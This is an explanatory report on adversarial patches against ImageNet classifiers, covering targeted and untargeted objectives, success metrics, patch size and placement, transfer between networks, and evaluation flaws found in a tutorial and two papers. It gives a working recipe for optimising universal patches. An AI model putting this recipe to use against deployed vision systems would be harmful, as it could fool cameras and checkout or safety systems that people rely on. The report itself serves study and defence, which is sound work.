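# Targeted and untargeted adversarial patches, and how well they transfer between network architectures

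## What is an adversarial patch, and what do "targeted" and "transfer" mean?

An adversarial patch is a small, contiguous region of an image whose pixels are optimised to make an image classifier err whenever the region is in view. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "banana" or "school bus". An attacker can paste the patch into an image file, or print it as a sticker and leave it in front of a camera.

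Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used network, output "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed their printed sticker on the table, VGG16 output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

That sticker is a targeted patch because its makers chose the class "toaster" in advance and optimised the sticker to produce it. An untargeted patch only has to make the classifier choose any wrong class. Either kind of patch "transfers" if it also works on a network that wasn't used to optimise it. VGG16 was one of the five networks Brown and colleagues used to optimise the sticker, so the tabletop result is not evidence of transfer.

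### Class scores and the ImageNet data

A classifier receives a picture $x$ as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and computes one score $z_k$ for every class $k$. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\Pr(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(z_i)}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture with one true class $y$ is $-\log \Pr(y \mid x)$. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true class almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each score $z_k$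 as $\Pr(k \mid x) - 1$ for the true class and $\Pr(k \mid x)$ for every other class. An attacker can use the same derivative to change the picture instead of the weights.

Most patch experiments use networks trained on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million hand-labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which was used for an annual competition. It has 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, and one true label per picture. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, the true class was missing from the competition winner's five best guesses for 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. Patches therefore work against classifiers that are very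 good on ordinary pictures.

The single label may be part of the reason. A photograph of a table can show several objects, but only one counts as correct, so Brown and colleagues suggest that a network learns to report the most salient one. A patch would then work by being more salient than any real object. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) looked for signs of this in *LaVAN* and found mixed evidence. They computed which pixels would have to change for a patched picture to regain its original class. Much of the change fell outside the patch, and in some pictures the patch was hardly involved. They show this on only a few pictures, and the pixels that are easiest to correct need not be the ones that caused the error, so the salience account is still plausible but not established.

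### Four families of convolutional network

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records the response at each position. This produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, which the next layer takes as input. Four ways of arranging these layers appear throughout the research on patches.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced **VGG16** and **VGG19**, named for their 16 and 19 weighted layers. Both networks stack layers of 3 by 3 filters, so that two layers in a row cover a 5 by 5 region of the input and three cover 7 by 7. They take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

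*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes **Inception**, a network design that runs filters of three sizes (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5) and a pooling step side by side on the same input, then joins their outputs into one stack. The paper's 22-layer version is called GoogLeNet. A later version, Inception-v3, takes larger pictures of 299 by 299 pixels.

**ResNet.** He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added a shortcut around each small group of layers, so that a block with input $u$ outputs $F(u) + u$. The layers inside the block only have to learn the difference $F(u)$ between input and output. This made very deep networks trainable, and the published residual networks have 18 to 152 layers.

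**DenseNet.** *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) kept the shortcuts but replaced addition with concatenation. Within a block, layer $\ell$ computes $u_\ell = H_\ell([u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{\ell-1}])$, where the square brackets mean that the feature maps of all earlier layers sit side by side. DenseNet-121, the dense network that appears most often below, has four such blocks.

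Residual and dense networks share much of their structure. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both begin with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels followed by the same pooling step, shrink the picture through grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side, and end by averaging each feature map and feeding the averages to a 1,000-way output layer. They differ in how the layers in between are connected and in their learned weights. A patch that transfers from one to the other does work across architectures, but the two are more similar to each other than either is to a network with no convolutions.

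### How a patch differs from faint noise

Research on fooling classifiers began with changes too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture make networks err with high confidence. Their fast method takes one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

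Here $J$ is the loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on the true class $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ is the direction to move the pixels to increase that loss. Every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$. *Tutorial 10*, a University of Amsterdam teaching notebook on adversarial attacks, applies this attack to a 34-layer ResNet with $\epsilon$ set to about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which raises the network's error rate from 19.1% to 93.6%.

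An adversarial patch covers only a small part of the picture, but the attacker can set the pixels there to any colour. A 50 by 50 patch on a 224 by 224 picture controls 7,500 of the picture's 150,528 colour values and can set each to anything in its range. Faint noise can change all of them, but only slightly. The patch is usually easy to see, but Brown and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because many systems run without anyone checking each picture, and a person who does notice the patch may take it for art. The practical advantage of a patch is that it can be placed in a scene as an object, whereas adding noise to every pixel requires access to the image file.

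Karmon and colleagues also tried patches with pixel values outside the range an image can hold, which they compared to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. These patches succeeded more often than patches with displayable colours, but no printer or screen could reproduce them, so their success rates should be reported separately.

### The patch operator and the targeted objective

Brown and colleagues describe the pasting of a patch with an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, transforms it by $t$ (a rotation or a change of scale, for instance), and places the result on the picture $x$ at location $l$. In terms of pixels this is a replacement under a mask:

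$$A(p, x, l, t) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \tilde{p}$$

The mask $m$ is the same size as the picture, with ones where the patch goes and zeros elsewhere. $\tilde{p}$ is the transformed patch, placed in position on an otherwise empty canvas, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020) uses this mask form. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) also use it in *ImageNet-Patch* and point out that it is differentiable. An attacker can therefore backpropagate the network's loss to the patch and change only the pixels under the mask.

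The optimisation then looks for the patch

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\left[\, \log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big) \right]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $p$ is the set of pixel values in the patch. Nothing else changes during the optimisation, and the network's weights stay fixed.
- $\hat{y}$ is the target class, the same for every picture.
- $x$ is a picture drawn at random from a training set.
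- $l$ and $t$ are a random location and a random transformation. (Some papers use $t$ for the target class, which invites confusion.)
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those draws.

In practice, the attacker estimates the average from a few pictures at a time. They paste the current patch into these pictures at random places, compute the gradient, adjust the patch slightly and repeat. Brown and colleagues adapted this procedure from Expectation over Transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had used to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

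Averaging over $x$ makes the patch universal, meaning that one patch works on any picture. The same $p$ has to work against every background, so a pattern that works only next to a particular banana gets a low average. Because of the logarithm, the optimisation gains most from the pictures on which the patch still fails. Raising the target class from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 on one of these pictures adds 2.3 to the objective, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 on an easy picture adds about 0.1. The training set can be small, and Pintor and colleagues optimised each of their patches on only 20 pictures.

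An image-specific patch is optimised for a single picture. Karmon and colleagues made such patches for one picture and one location at a time. When they shifted a patch by a single pixel, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. Moving the patch to another picture also failed, unless a border of the original picture was moved with it. When they instead drew a random picture and a random location at each optimisation step, the patches worked on pictures and in locations they had not been optimised for. An image-specific patch has an easier task and can be smaller, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of a universal patch.

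### The untargeted objective

Write $\ell(x', k) = -\log \Pr(k \mid x')$ for the loss of a patched picture $x'$ on class $k$, and $y_x$ for the true class of picture $x$. The two objectives are then

$$\text{targeted:} \quad \min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \ell\big(A(p, x, l, t),\; \hat{y}\big) \,\big]$$

$$\text{untargeted:} \quad \min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\big[ -\ell\big(A(p, x, l, t),\; y_x\big) \,\big]$$

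A targeted attack minimises the loss on the target class, which is equivalent to Brown and colleagues' objective of maximising that class's log-probability. An untargeted attack maximises the loss on the true class. Pintor and colleagues note that an attacker can switch between the two by swapping the label and inverting the sign, without changing the rest of the code.

The small edit changes how the optimisation updates the patch, as the derivative of the loss shows. A step on the targeted objective pushes the score of $\hat{y}$ up and the score of every other class down. A step on the untargeted objective pushes the score of the true class down and raises the score of each other class in proportion to the probability that class already has. For a picture of a husky, the class that rises fastest may well be Eskimo dog, and an untargeted patch that causes this confusion has fully succeeded.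 A patch with the target class "toaster" has to make the network classify the husky, and every other picture, as a toaster, even when that class starts with a very low probability.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses cross-entropy loss for targeted patches, but for untargeted ones it minimises the margin $z_y - \max_{r \neq y} z_r$, the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is below zero exactly when the classifier errs.

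### Measuring success

Two quantities describe what a finished patch does. The target success rate $S_k$ is the share of patched pictures for which the target class is among the network's $k$ highest outputs. The accuracy under patch $R_k$ is the share for which the true class is still among them:

$$S_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} \in \text{top}_k(A(p, x, l, t))\}\big], \qquad R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y_x \in \text{top}_k(A(p, x, l, t))\}\big]$$

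The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the statement in braces holds and zero otherwise. The average is now over test pictures that the attacker did not use to optimise the patch. Pintor and colleagues call $R_k$ "robust accuracy" and report both it and the error rate, $1 - R_k$, for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. When $k$ is omitted, it is 1.

When $k = 1$, $S_1$ cannot exceed $1 - R_1$ on pictures whose true class is not the target, because assigning such a picture to the target class is also an error. The difference between $S_1$ and $1 - R_1$ is the share of these pictures that the network assigns to some third class. This bound does not hold when $k = 5$, because the target class and the true class can both be among the top five. The top-5 target success rate can therefore be high even when the network still ranks the true class first.

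The two rates also have different baselines. With 1,000 classes, a patch that does nothing leaves the target success rate at about 0.1%. The error rate starts much higher, at 19.1% on clean pictures for the 34-layer ResNet in *Tutorial 10*. To measure the patch's effect on the error rate, one can subtract the clean error rate or count only pictures that the network classified correctly without the patch. Croce and colleagues use "success rate" for the count over initially correct pictures and "robust error" for the count over all pictures.

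Other choices in the counting can matter more than they appear to:

- Some researchers require high confidence. Over Karmon and colleagues' universal patches with displayable colours, the target class came first in 74.1% of attempts, but it reached a probability of 0.9 in only 28.3%.
- Some leave out test pictures that already belong to the target class, since nothing is gained by "fooling" the network there. On a test set with equally common classes this moves the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point.
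- The evaluation code in *Tutorial 10* pastes the patch at four random places in turn, to average out luck, but never restores the picture in between. By the fourth count a picture can carry four copies. Success rates from this code average over one to four patches per picture and probably overstate what a single patch achieves.

Size matters too, and papers report it sometimes as a side length and sometimes as a share of the picture. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, which gives these conversions for square patches:

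| Side in pixels | Pixels covered | Patch area | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.8% | Croce and colleagues, untargeted, image-specific |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% | *Tutorial 10*, targeted, universal |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.2% | Croce and colleagues, targeted, image-specific |
| 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% | Pintor and colleagues and Croce and colleagues, targeted, universal |
| 64 | 4,096 | 8.2% | *Tutorial 10*, targeted, universal |

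Doubling a patch's side quadruples its area, so a 64-pixel patch covers four times as much of the picture as a 32-pixel one. Inception-v3 takes a larger input, 299 by 299 pixels, so a patch of a given size covers a smaller share of it. Karmon and colleagues' patches of 42 by 42 pixels cover 2.0% of this input, the same share as a 32-pixel patch on the smaller format.

### Source network, test network and access

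The source network is the one whose gradients or outputs the attacker used to optimise the patch. The test network is the one that receives the finished patch. The experiment measures how well the optimisation worked if the two networks are the same, and transfer if they differ. Every metric above still applies to transfer, but is computed from the test network's outputs.

Researchers knew that adversarial pictures could transfer between networks before patches existed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on separate data. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) tested single noise patterns on many pictures across six architectures, and the pattern computed on VGG-19 changed the output for more than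 53% of pictures on each of the other five. Both papers made faint changes to the whole picture and counted any wrong output as a success. Their results give some reason to expect untargeted patches to transfer, but much less reason to expect a targeted patch to produce its chosen class on another network.

"Transferable" does not always refer to transfer between networks. Karmon and colleagues call their patches "transferable" because they work on new pictures and in new locations, but state in the same paper that the patches are specific to the network that produced them. In this report's terms, those patches are universal, and their transfer is untested. *Universal adversarial perturbations* uses a separate term, "cross-model universality", for transfer between networks.

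Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do neither. Transfer lets an attacker optimise a patch with full access to a source network, perhaps one downloaded from a public library, and then use it on a black-box test network. *Tutorial 10* recommends keeping a network's weights private as the easiest protection against white-box attacks, but a patch that transfers from another network can still fool the private one.

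A "black-box" attack does not necessarily involve transfer. Brown and colleagues make their black-box patches using four source networks and test the finished patches on a fifth, so their black-box success rate measures transfer. Croce and colleagues use no such source networks. Their method changes the patch at random, submits patched pictures to the attacked network and uses the class scores to decide which changes to keep, with a limit of up to 100,000 queries for a universal patch. Their success rate therefore measures how well a patch can be fitted to a network using only its outputs.

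## How is a targeted patch optimised, and what decides its success on its own network?

An attacker who has a network's weights can make a working targeted patch in a minute or two on one graphics processor. *Tutorial 10* publishes its full code and results, so a reader can follow every step and check how the notebook counts successes. It optimises patches on ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, and tests them on that same network.

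### The recipe

The notebook comes with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, five for each of the 1,000 classes. The code sets aside 500 at random and optimises the patch on the other 4,500.

A patch with a side of 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and one with a side of 64 pixels has 12,288. Gradient descent works most simply on numbers that can take any value, but a colour value cannot, so the code optimises an unrestricted number $w$ for each one and converts it to a brightness between 0 and 1:

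$$p = \frac{\tanh(w) + 1}{2}$$

The function tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, so every update produces colours that a screen can show. Every $w$ starts at zero, which makes the initial patch a uniform mid-grey. The slope of the conversion, $(1 - \tanh^2 w)/2$, is largest at mid-grey and almost zero near the two extremes, so a colour value near an extreme changes very slowly.

Each update has four steps:

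1. Load 32 pictures and paste the current patch into each at its own random position.
2. Run the pictures through ResNet-34 and compute the cross-entropy loss, with the target class as the label for every picture, whatever it shows.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the numbers $w$, leaving the network's weights as they are.
4. Change $w$ by gradient descent with momentum:

$$v \leftarrow 0.8\,v + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,v$$

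$g$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the 32 pictures, and $v$ is a running sum in which older gradients fade. A direction that helps in batch after batch builds up to five times the effect of a single gradient, while directions that help only with particular pictures or positions tend to cancel out. Five passes over the 4,500 pictures, in full batches of 32, give 700 updates.

Pintor and colleagues instead made 5,000 passes over their 20 pictures, with a step size of 1 rather than 0.1. So a universal patch can be trained on many pictures used a few times or on a few pictures used thousands of times. Overfitting seems to be a minor problem in the tutorial, where patches in most experiments did as well on the 500 held-out pictures as on the others. The tutorial's explanation is that a patch has so few pixels.

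The tutorial varies only the patch's position, without the random rotations and changes of scale that Brown and colleagues used. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) measured how optimising a patch for many angles affects its success against ResNet-50. They chose 100 ImageNet classes at random as targets, optimised a patch for each, and tested it on 512 pictures. Patches optimised over a wide range of angles did better on average across all angles, but worse at their best angle. The tutorial's patches are always upright and full size, so its success rates are probably higher than the same network would give for patches meant to be printed and photographed.

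### Results for five classes and three sizes

The tutorial uses five target classes, chosen arbitrarily to cover different kinds of object. The table gives the target success rate in percent, with the top-5 rate in brackets.

| Target class | 32 × 32 pixels (2.0% of the picture) | 48 × 48 pixels (4.6%) | 64 × 64 pixels (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | 48.89 (72.02) | 90.48 (98.12) | 98.58 (99.93) |
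| goldfish | 69.53 (86.31) | 93.53 (99.07) | 98.34 (99.95) |
| school bus | 78.79 (91.64) | 93.95 (99.15) | 98.22 (99.89) |
| lipstick | 43.36 (70.10) | 86.05 (96.86) | 96.41 (99.73) |
| pineapple | 79.74 (92.23) | 94.48 (99.26) | 98.72 (99.96) |

The average success rate over the five classes rises from 64% at 32 pixels to 92% at 48 and 98% at 64. The gap between the best and worst classes shrinks from 36 points at the smallest size to 2 at the largest. In many of the failures at 32 pixels, the target class still ranks in the top five. With the lipstick patch, for example, "lipstick" is in the top five for 70% of pictures but in first place for only 43%.

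### The evaluation code probably counts pictures with several patches

These rates are probably too high for a single patch. The evaluation code calls a placement function four times for each batch, and that function writes the patch directly into the batch. The code never copies the batch first, so patches from earlier calls are not removed before the next one is added.

The original batch keeps its patches, and the next call adds to them, even though one line moves the patched pictures to the graphics processor. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.Tensor.to*, that command returns either the same data or a new copy, and neither result removes the patches from the original batch. The function that displays example predictions elsewhere in the notebook does copy its pictures first, so the missing copy here looks like an oversight. The optimisation is unaffected, because it loads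 fresh pictures for every update.

Some doubt remains, because the notebook reads its table from a saved file that an earlier version of the code may have produced. But the numbers fit repeated counting. Leaving out the five pictures of the target class, there are 4,995 pictures to test. In a single pass, 4,519 successes would give 90.47% and 4,520 would give 90.49%. The table lists 90.48% for the 48-pixel toaster patch, which is possible with four passes but not with one. This supports the four passes, but doesn't show that the patches piled up from one pass to the next.

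A little algebra limits how large the error can be. Let $s_n$ be the success rate after $n$ pastings. The table then reports

$$a = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4}{4}$$

and the single-patch rate is $s_1$. No rate can exceed 1, so $s_1$ is at least $4a - 3$. If extra copies help the attack, $s_1$ is also at most $a$. For the 64-pixel patches this leaves little room: the pineapple patch alone succeeds on 94.9% to 98.7% of pictures, and the lipstick patch on 85.6% to 96.4%. For the 32-pixel pineapple patch the range is 19% to 80%, and for the 32-pixel lipstick patch the formula gives no useful lower limit at all. The lower ends assume that the later copies never fail, so the true values are likely to be well above them.

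The small patches probably gain the most from the extra copies. Four 32-pixel patches that don't overlap cover as much of the picture as one 64-pixel patch. When two copies overlap, the later one hides part of the earlier one. Under the tutorial's placement rule, this happens about 9% of the time with two 32-pixel patches and 41% of the time with two 64-pixel patches. The real effect of size is therefore probably larger than the table shows. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), a paper on detecting patches, reports results for one, two and four 32-pixel patches separately.

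### Why larger patches succeed more often

Fendley and colleagues also found that size mattered more than rotation or position. Success dropped sharply once the patch's side fell below 30% of the picture's, or 67 pixels on a 224-pixel picture. The tutorial's 48-pixel patches still average 92% success, but their task was easier because Fendley and colleagues' patches had to work over a range of sizes. Patches optimised at large sizes also worked better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues suggest that optimisation with more pixels relies less on any single one and finds patterns that remain at lower resolution.

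Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, give a more mechanical account. Each of the 49 cells in a residual network's final 7 by 7 grid holds a list of numbers called a feature vector, and the score of class $y$ depends only on the average of these vectors:

$$z_y = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij} \cdot w_y + b_y$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the vector in cell $(i,j)$, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the output layer's weights and bias for class $y$. If a patch produces a few extremely long vectors pointing towards the target class, they can dominate the average and outweigh the vectors in all the cells that still represent the rest of the picture.

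How long do they have to be? Write $\tilde f_{ij}$ for a cell's vector in the clean picture and $f^*_{ij}$ for the change the patch causes in it. Yu and colleagues assume that the weight vectors of the true and the target class are equally long and at right angles. Per unit of length, a change can then favour the target class over the true class by at most $\sqrt{2}$. If the clean vectors all point exactly towards the true class, the patch succeeds when

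$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert f^*_{ij} \rVert > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sum_{i,j} \lVert \tilde f_{ij} \rVert$$

The lengths of all the changes must add up to at least 71% of the total length of the clean vectors. A patch's influence is strongest at its own position and fades quickly with distance, so a few cells have to supply most of that total. Yu and colleagues estimated that for a patch covering 5% of the picture on ResNet-50, the largest change should be at least 2.2 times as long as the average clean vector. This held for 99.2% of the pictures they tested. In a related measurement at several depths, the ratio grew from 1.05 in an early group of layers to 3.39 in the last, so the patch's advantage grows with depth.

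The inequality also helps explain the size effect. Each of the 49 cells corresponds to a 32-pixel step in the picture, so a 32-pixel patch is about one cell wide and a 64-pixel patch is about two. The larger patch can therefore spread the required change over more cells, with less extreme vectors in each. The assumptions are idealised, but when Yu and colleagues capped the length of the feature vectors inside the network, its accuracy under white-box patch attacks improved, as expected if the patches work by producing long vectors.

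### Where the patch goes

Fendley and colleagues compared patches placed at random with patches placed where the image mattered most, and least, to the network's output. The most important positions, where a patch might be expected to cover the object the network would otherwise recognise, gave only a slight, statistically insignificant gain. Using the same placement rule during optimisation and testing mattered more. Position did seem to make a difference for the 15 least successful target classes. For these classes, patches optimised at random positions averaged 24% success when placed where the image mattered least, 35% at random positions and 43% where it mattered most.

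A newer method depends far more on where the patch is placed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to generate patches that push the classifier towards the target class while still resembling a given starting image. During training, they place each patch at the point that a heatmap from a ResNet-50 marks as most relevant to the target class. On ResNet-50, the 32-pixel patches had a target success rate of 97.8% at that point but only 5.0% at random positions. On DenseNet-121, larger patches did worse at random positions, with 14.6% at 64 pixels against 29.5% at 32. The method most likely depends on position because its patches were trained at one kind of position, whereas the tutorial's patches were trained to work anywhere.

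An attacker who can try many positions on each picture can cause errors on many more pictures. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted Pintor and colleagues' ready-made patches at thousands of positions per picture and tested ResNet-50 on the results. The 50-pixel "plate" patch caused an error on 39% of pictures when placed at random, but 84% of pictures had at least one position where it caused an error. These figures count any error, and ResNet-50 was not among the networks used to optimise the patches, so they are weak evidence of how often a patch produces its target class on its own network.

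### Why some target classes are harder than others

According to the tutorial, it is hard to explain why "toaster" and "lipstick" lag behind at 32 pixels. Five classes are also too few to show how widely success can vary. Fendley and colleagues tested 100 target classes, always placing the patch at random positions. The best 15 classes averaged 95%, the middle 15 averaged 84% and the worst 15 averaged 35%. "Banjo" reached 98% and "alp" only 6%.

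Fendley and colleagues suggest that the size, deformability or uniformity of the real objects could be responsible, but they did not test this. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which experimented with changes spread over the whole picture, suggests that networks may recognise some classes by colours or broad, smooth structure that are hard for an attack to imitate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, attacks targeting "road" succeeded in 15% to 27% of cases, depending on the network, while those targeting "bicycle" succeeded in 85% to 96%. An alp is also a broad landscape with few small identifying details, so the explanation is plausible there. It fits the tutorial's classes less well, because a lipstick is a small object with a distinctive shape and should fit into a small patch more easily than a school bus, yet the school bus patch did much better.

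Some of the difficulty seems to depend on the class rather than the particular network. *TPatch* (2024), which studies patches designed to work only when the attacker sends a trigger, reports success rates on Inception-v3 from 0.04% for "trolleybus" to over 99% for "traffic light". The classes with the lowest success rates were largely the same on other models.

Chance in the optimisation may also explain some of the 36-point gap at 32 pixels. The tutorial reports one patch for each class and size, so its table can't show whether a class is hard or its run was unlucky. Repeating each run with different random pictures and positions would show how much of the gap remains.

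### Sen and Dasgupta's results on three networks

Sen and Dasgupta (2023) report the same kind of table, with five other target classes, for ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and the larger dense network DenseNet-161 in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*. Each cell gives the target success rates, in percent, for patches of 32, 48 and 64 pixels.

| Target class | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
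|---|---|---|---|
| cock | 78.75 / 92.01 / 97.82 | 0.00 / 0.27 / 0.94 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 |
| balloon | 81.17 / 92.35 / 97.44 | 85.06 / 95.67 / 98.76 | 14.70 / 35.41 / 40.25 |
| computer keyboard | 0.04 / 68.46 / 92.97 | 17.17 / 80.81 / 97.22 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 47.46 |
| electric guitar | 54.47 / 87.08 / 95.93 | 70.14 / 93.64 / 98.76 | 1.91 / 5.97 / 46.74 |
| radio | 22.35 / 75.49 / 94.03 | 7.73 / 81.34 / 95.59 | 0.53 / 8.88 / 43.44 |

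The ResNet-34 column repeats the tutorial's pattern, with large differences between classes at 32 pixels and success above 90% for all of them at 64. The keyboard patch is an outlier, succeeding on 0.04% of pictures at 32 pixels, which is no better than using no patch, and on 68% at 48 pixels. Given this jump, it seems more likely that the 32-pixel optimisation failed to make progress than that a small patch cannot force this class. More updates or a different starting pattern might have made it work.

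To interpret the other two columns, one needs to know how Sen and Dasgupta made the patches. Their chapter describes choosing five images at random to use as patches, but doesn't describe any optimisation. Ordinary photographs can't explain these success rates, since Brown and colleagues found that pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked poorly. The patches must have been optimised somehow, and there is good evidence that Sen and Dasgupta used the tutorial's notebook. Their error rates for ResNet-34 are identical to the tutorial's, at 19.10% for the top class and 4.30% for the top five on clean pictures, and 93.56% under the fast gradient attack.

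A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (Sen, Sen and Chatterjee, 2023), makes the connection almost certain. This separate work with nearly the same title tests patches on ResNet-101, AlexNet and RegNetY. For the target class "toaster", it reports 48.89%, 90.48% and 98.58% on both AlexNet and RegNetY, and the same figures on ResNet-101 except for one digit. These are the tutorial's ResNet-34 results. The notebook's code looks up saved results by class name, so it would return the old toaster numbers whichever network was loaded. The toaster rows are therefore almost certainly not measurements on those three networks, and the paper's conclusion that "toaster" was generally the most effective patch has little support.

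Sen and Dasgupta probably used the tutorial's evaluation function as well. Their lowest nonzero rate is 0.01%, but one success among 4,995 pictures would be 0.02%, so they must have counted each picture more than once. If they did use that function, their rates also combine results from pictures with one to four patches and are too high for a single patch.

It is harder to establish whether they optimised separate patches for each network. They probably did for GoogLeNet in most cases, because the success rate is higher on GoogLeNet than on ResNet-34 in 11 of the 15 combinations of class and size, which would be strange if the patches had been fitted to ResNet-34. The "cock" patches are the exception. At the largest size, their success rate is 97.8% on ResNet-34 but 0.9% on GoogLeNet. A possible reason is that the notebook saves each patch under its class and size but not its network, and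 loads any existing file with that name instead of optimising a new patch. Anyone who switches networks without deleting the files will test the old network's patches on the new network.

The same thing may have happened with all five classes on DenseNet-161, where no 64-pixel patch reaches 50%. On the other networks in the two papers, every 64-pixel patch except the "cock" patch on GoogLeNet exceeds 50%, and most exceed 90%. But Kazoom and colleagues reached 99.7% on DenseNet-121 with a 32-pixel patch in a well-chosen position, and Sen and Dasgupta's DenseNet-161 results may measure transfer without being labelled that way, so these numbers are not good evidence that dense networks resist targeted patches.

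## How much harder is it to force a chosen class than to cause any error?

As noted earlier, a patch's target success rate can't exceed its error rate on pictures outside the target class. The same holds for the best possible patches. For a fixed set of allowed patches $\mathcal{P}$ (a given size, shape and range of colours),

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big(1 - R_1(p)\big) \;\ge\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} S_1(p)$$

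because an attacker who only wants errors could always use the patch with the highest target success. Forcing a chosen class is never easier in principle, so what remains to measure is the size of the gap. Measured gaps can mislead in two ways. Many experiments give the targeted attack a larger patch, and an optimisation may stop well short of the best patch for either goal.

### Counting the same patches both ways

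Karmon and colleagues scored the same image-specific patches by three standards, which allows a simple comparison. In each trial they sampled an image, a target class and a position near a corner, then optimised a patch against Inception-v3. The patch covered 2% of the image, and its pixel values were unrestricted. Each step raised the target's score and lowered the score of the current top class. Optimisation stopped when the target reached a probability of 0.9 or after 10,000 steps.

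The target class was the network's top prediction in 91% of trials and reached a probability of 0.9 in 79%. The network's prediction changed from its original class in 98% of trials. Forcing the target class therefore succeeded 7 percentage points less often than causing any error, and about 93% of the errors were the target class.

Karmon and colleagues give the number of trials as 100 in one sentence and 110 in another. The rounded percentages fit both totals, as 79, 91 and 98 out of 100 or as 87, 100 and 108 out of 110. Elsewhere they report 75 high-confidence successes out of 100, which fits neither set of counts. The gap is only seven or eight trials, so a repeat could easily move it by a few points.

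All of these patches had a target class, so the 98% also isn't the success rate of an untargeted attack. An attacker who wanted only errors would have optimised for errors, and might have succeeded with a smaller patch or fewer steps.

Karmon and colleagues used one universal patch for each of 14 target classes, pasting it into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures. With displayable colours, target success was 74.1%, as reported earlier, and the error rate was 78.9%, a gap of about 5 points. Unrestricted pixel values raised target success to 89% and the error rate to 100%, widening the gap to 11 points.

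The scores behind these averages vary widely between targets. On pictures of bananas, the average score for the target class was 0.98 out of 1 with the "baseball" patch but 0.06 with the "volcano" patch. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a class with local structure, such as the stitching on a ball, more easily than one defined by its overall shape. Scores also depend on the picture under the patch. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch averaged only 0.18, and none of the other 13 patches averaged more than 0.02.

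The gap probably shrinks as the patch grows. Kazoom and colleagues report two rates for a residual network at several sizes, which their appendix defines as the error rate and the target success rate:

| Side in pixels | Error rate | Target success rate | Share of errors that are the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.3% | 5.5% | 28% |
| 16 | 80.2% | 67.5% | 84% |
| 32 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 96% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% |

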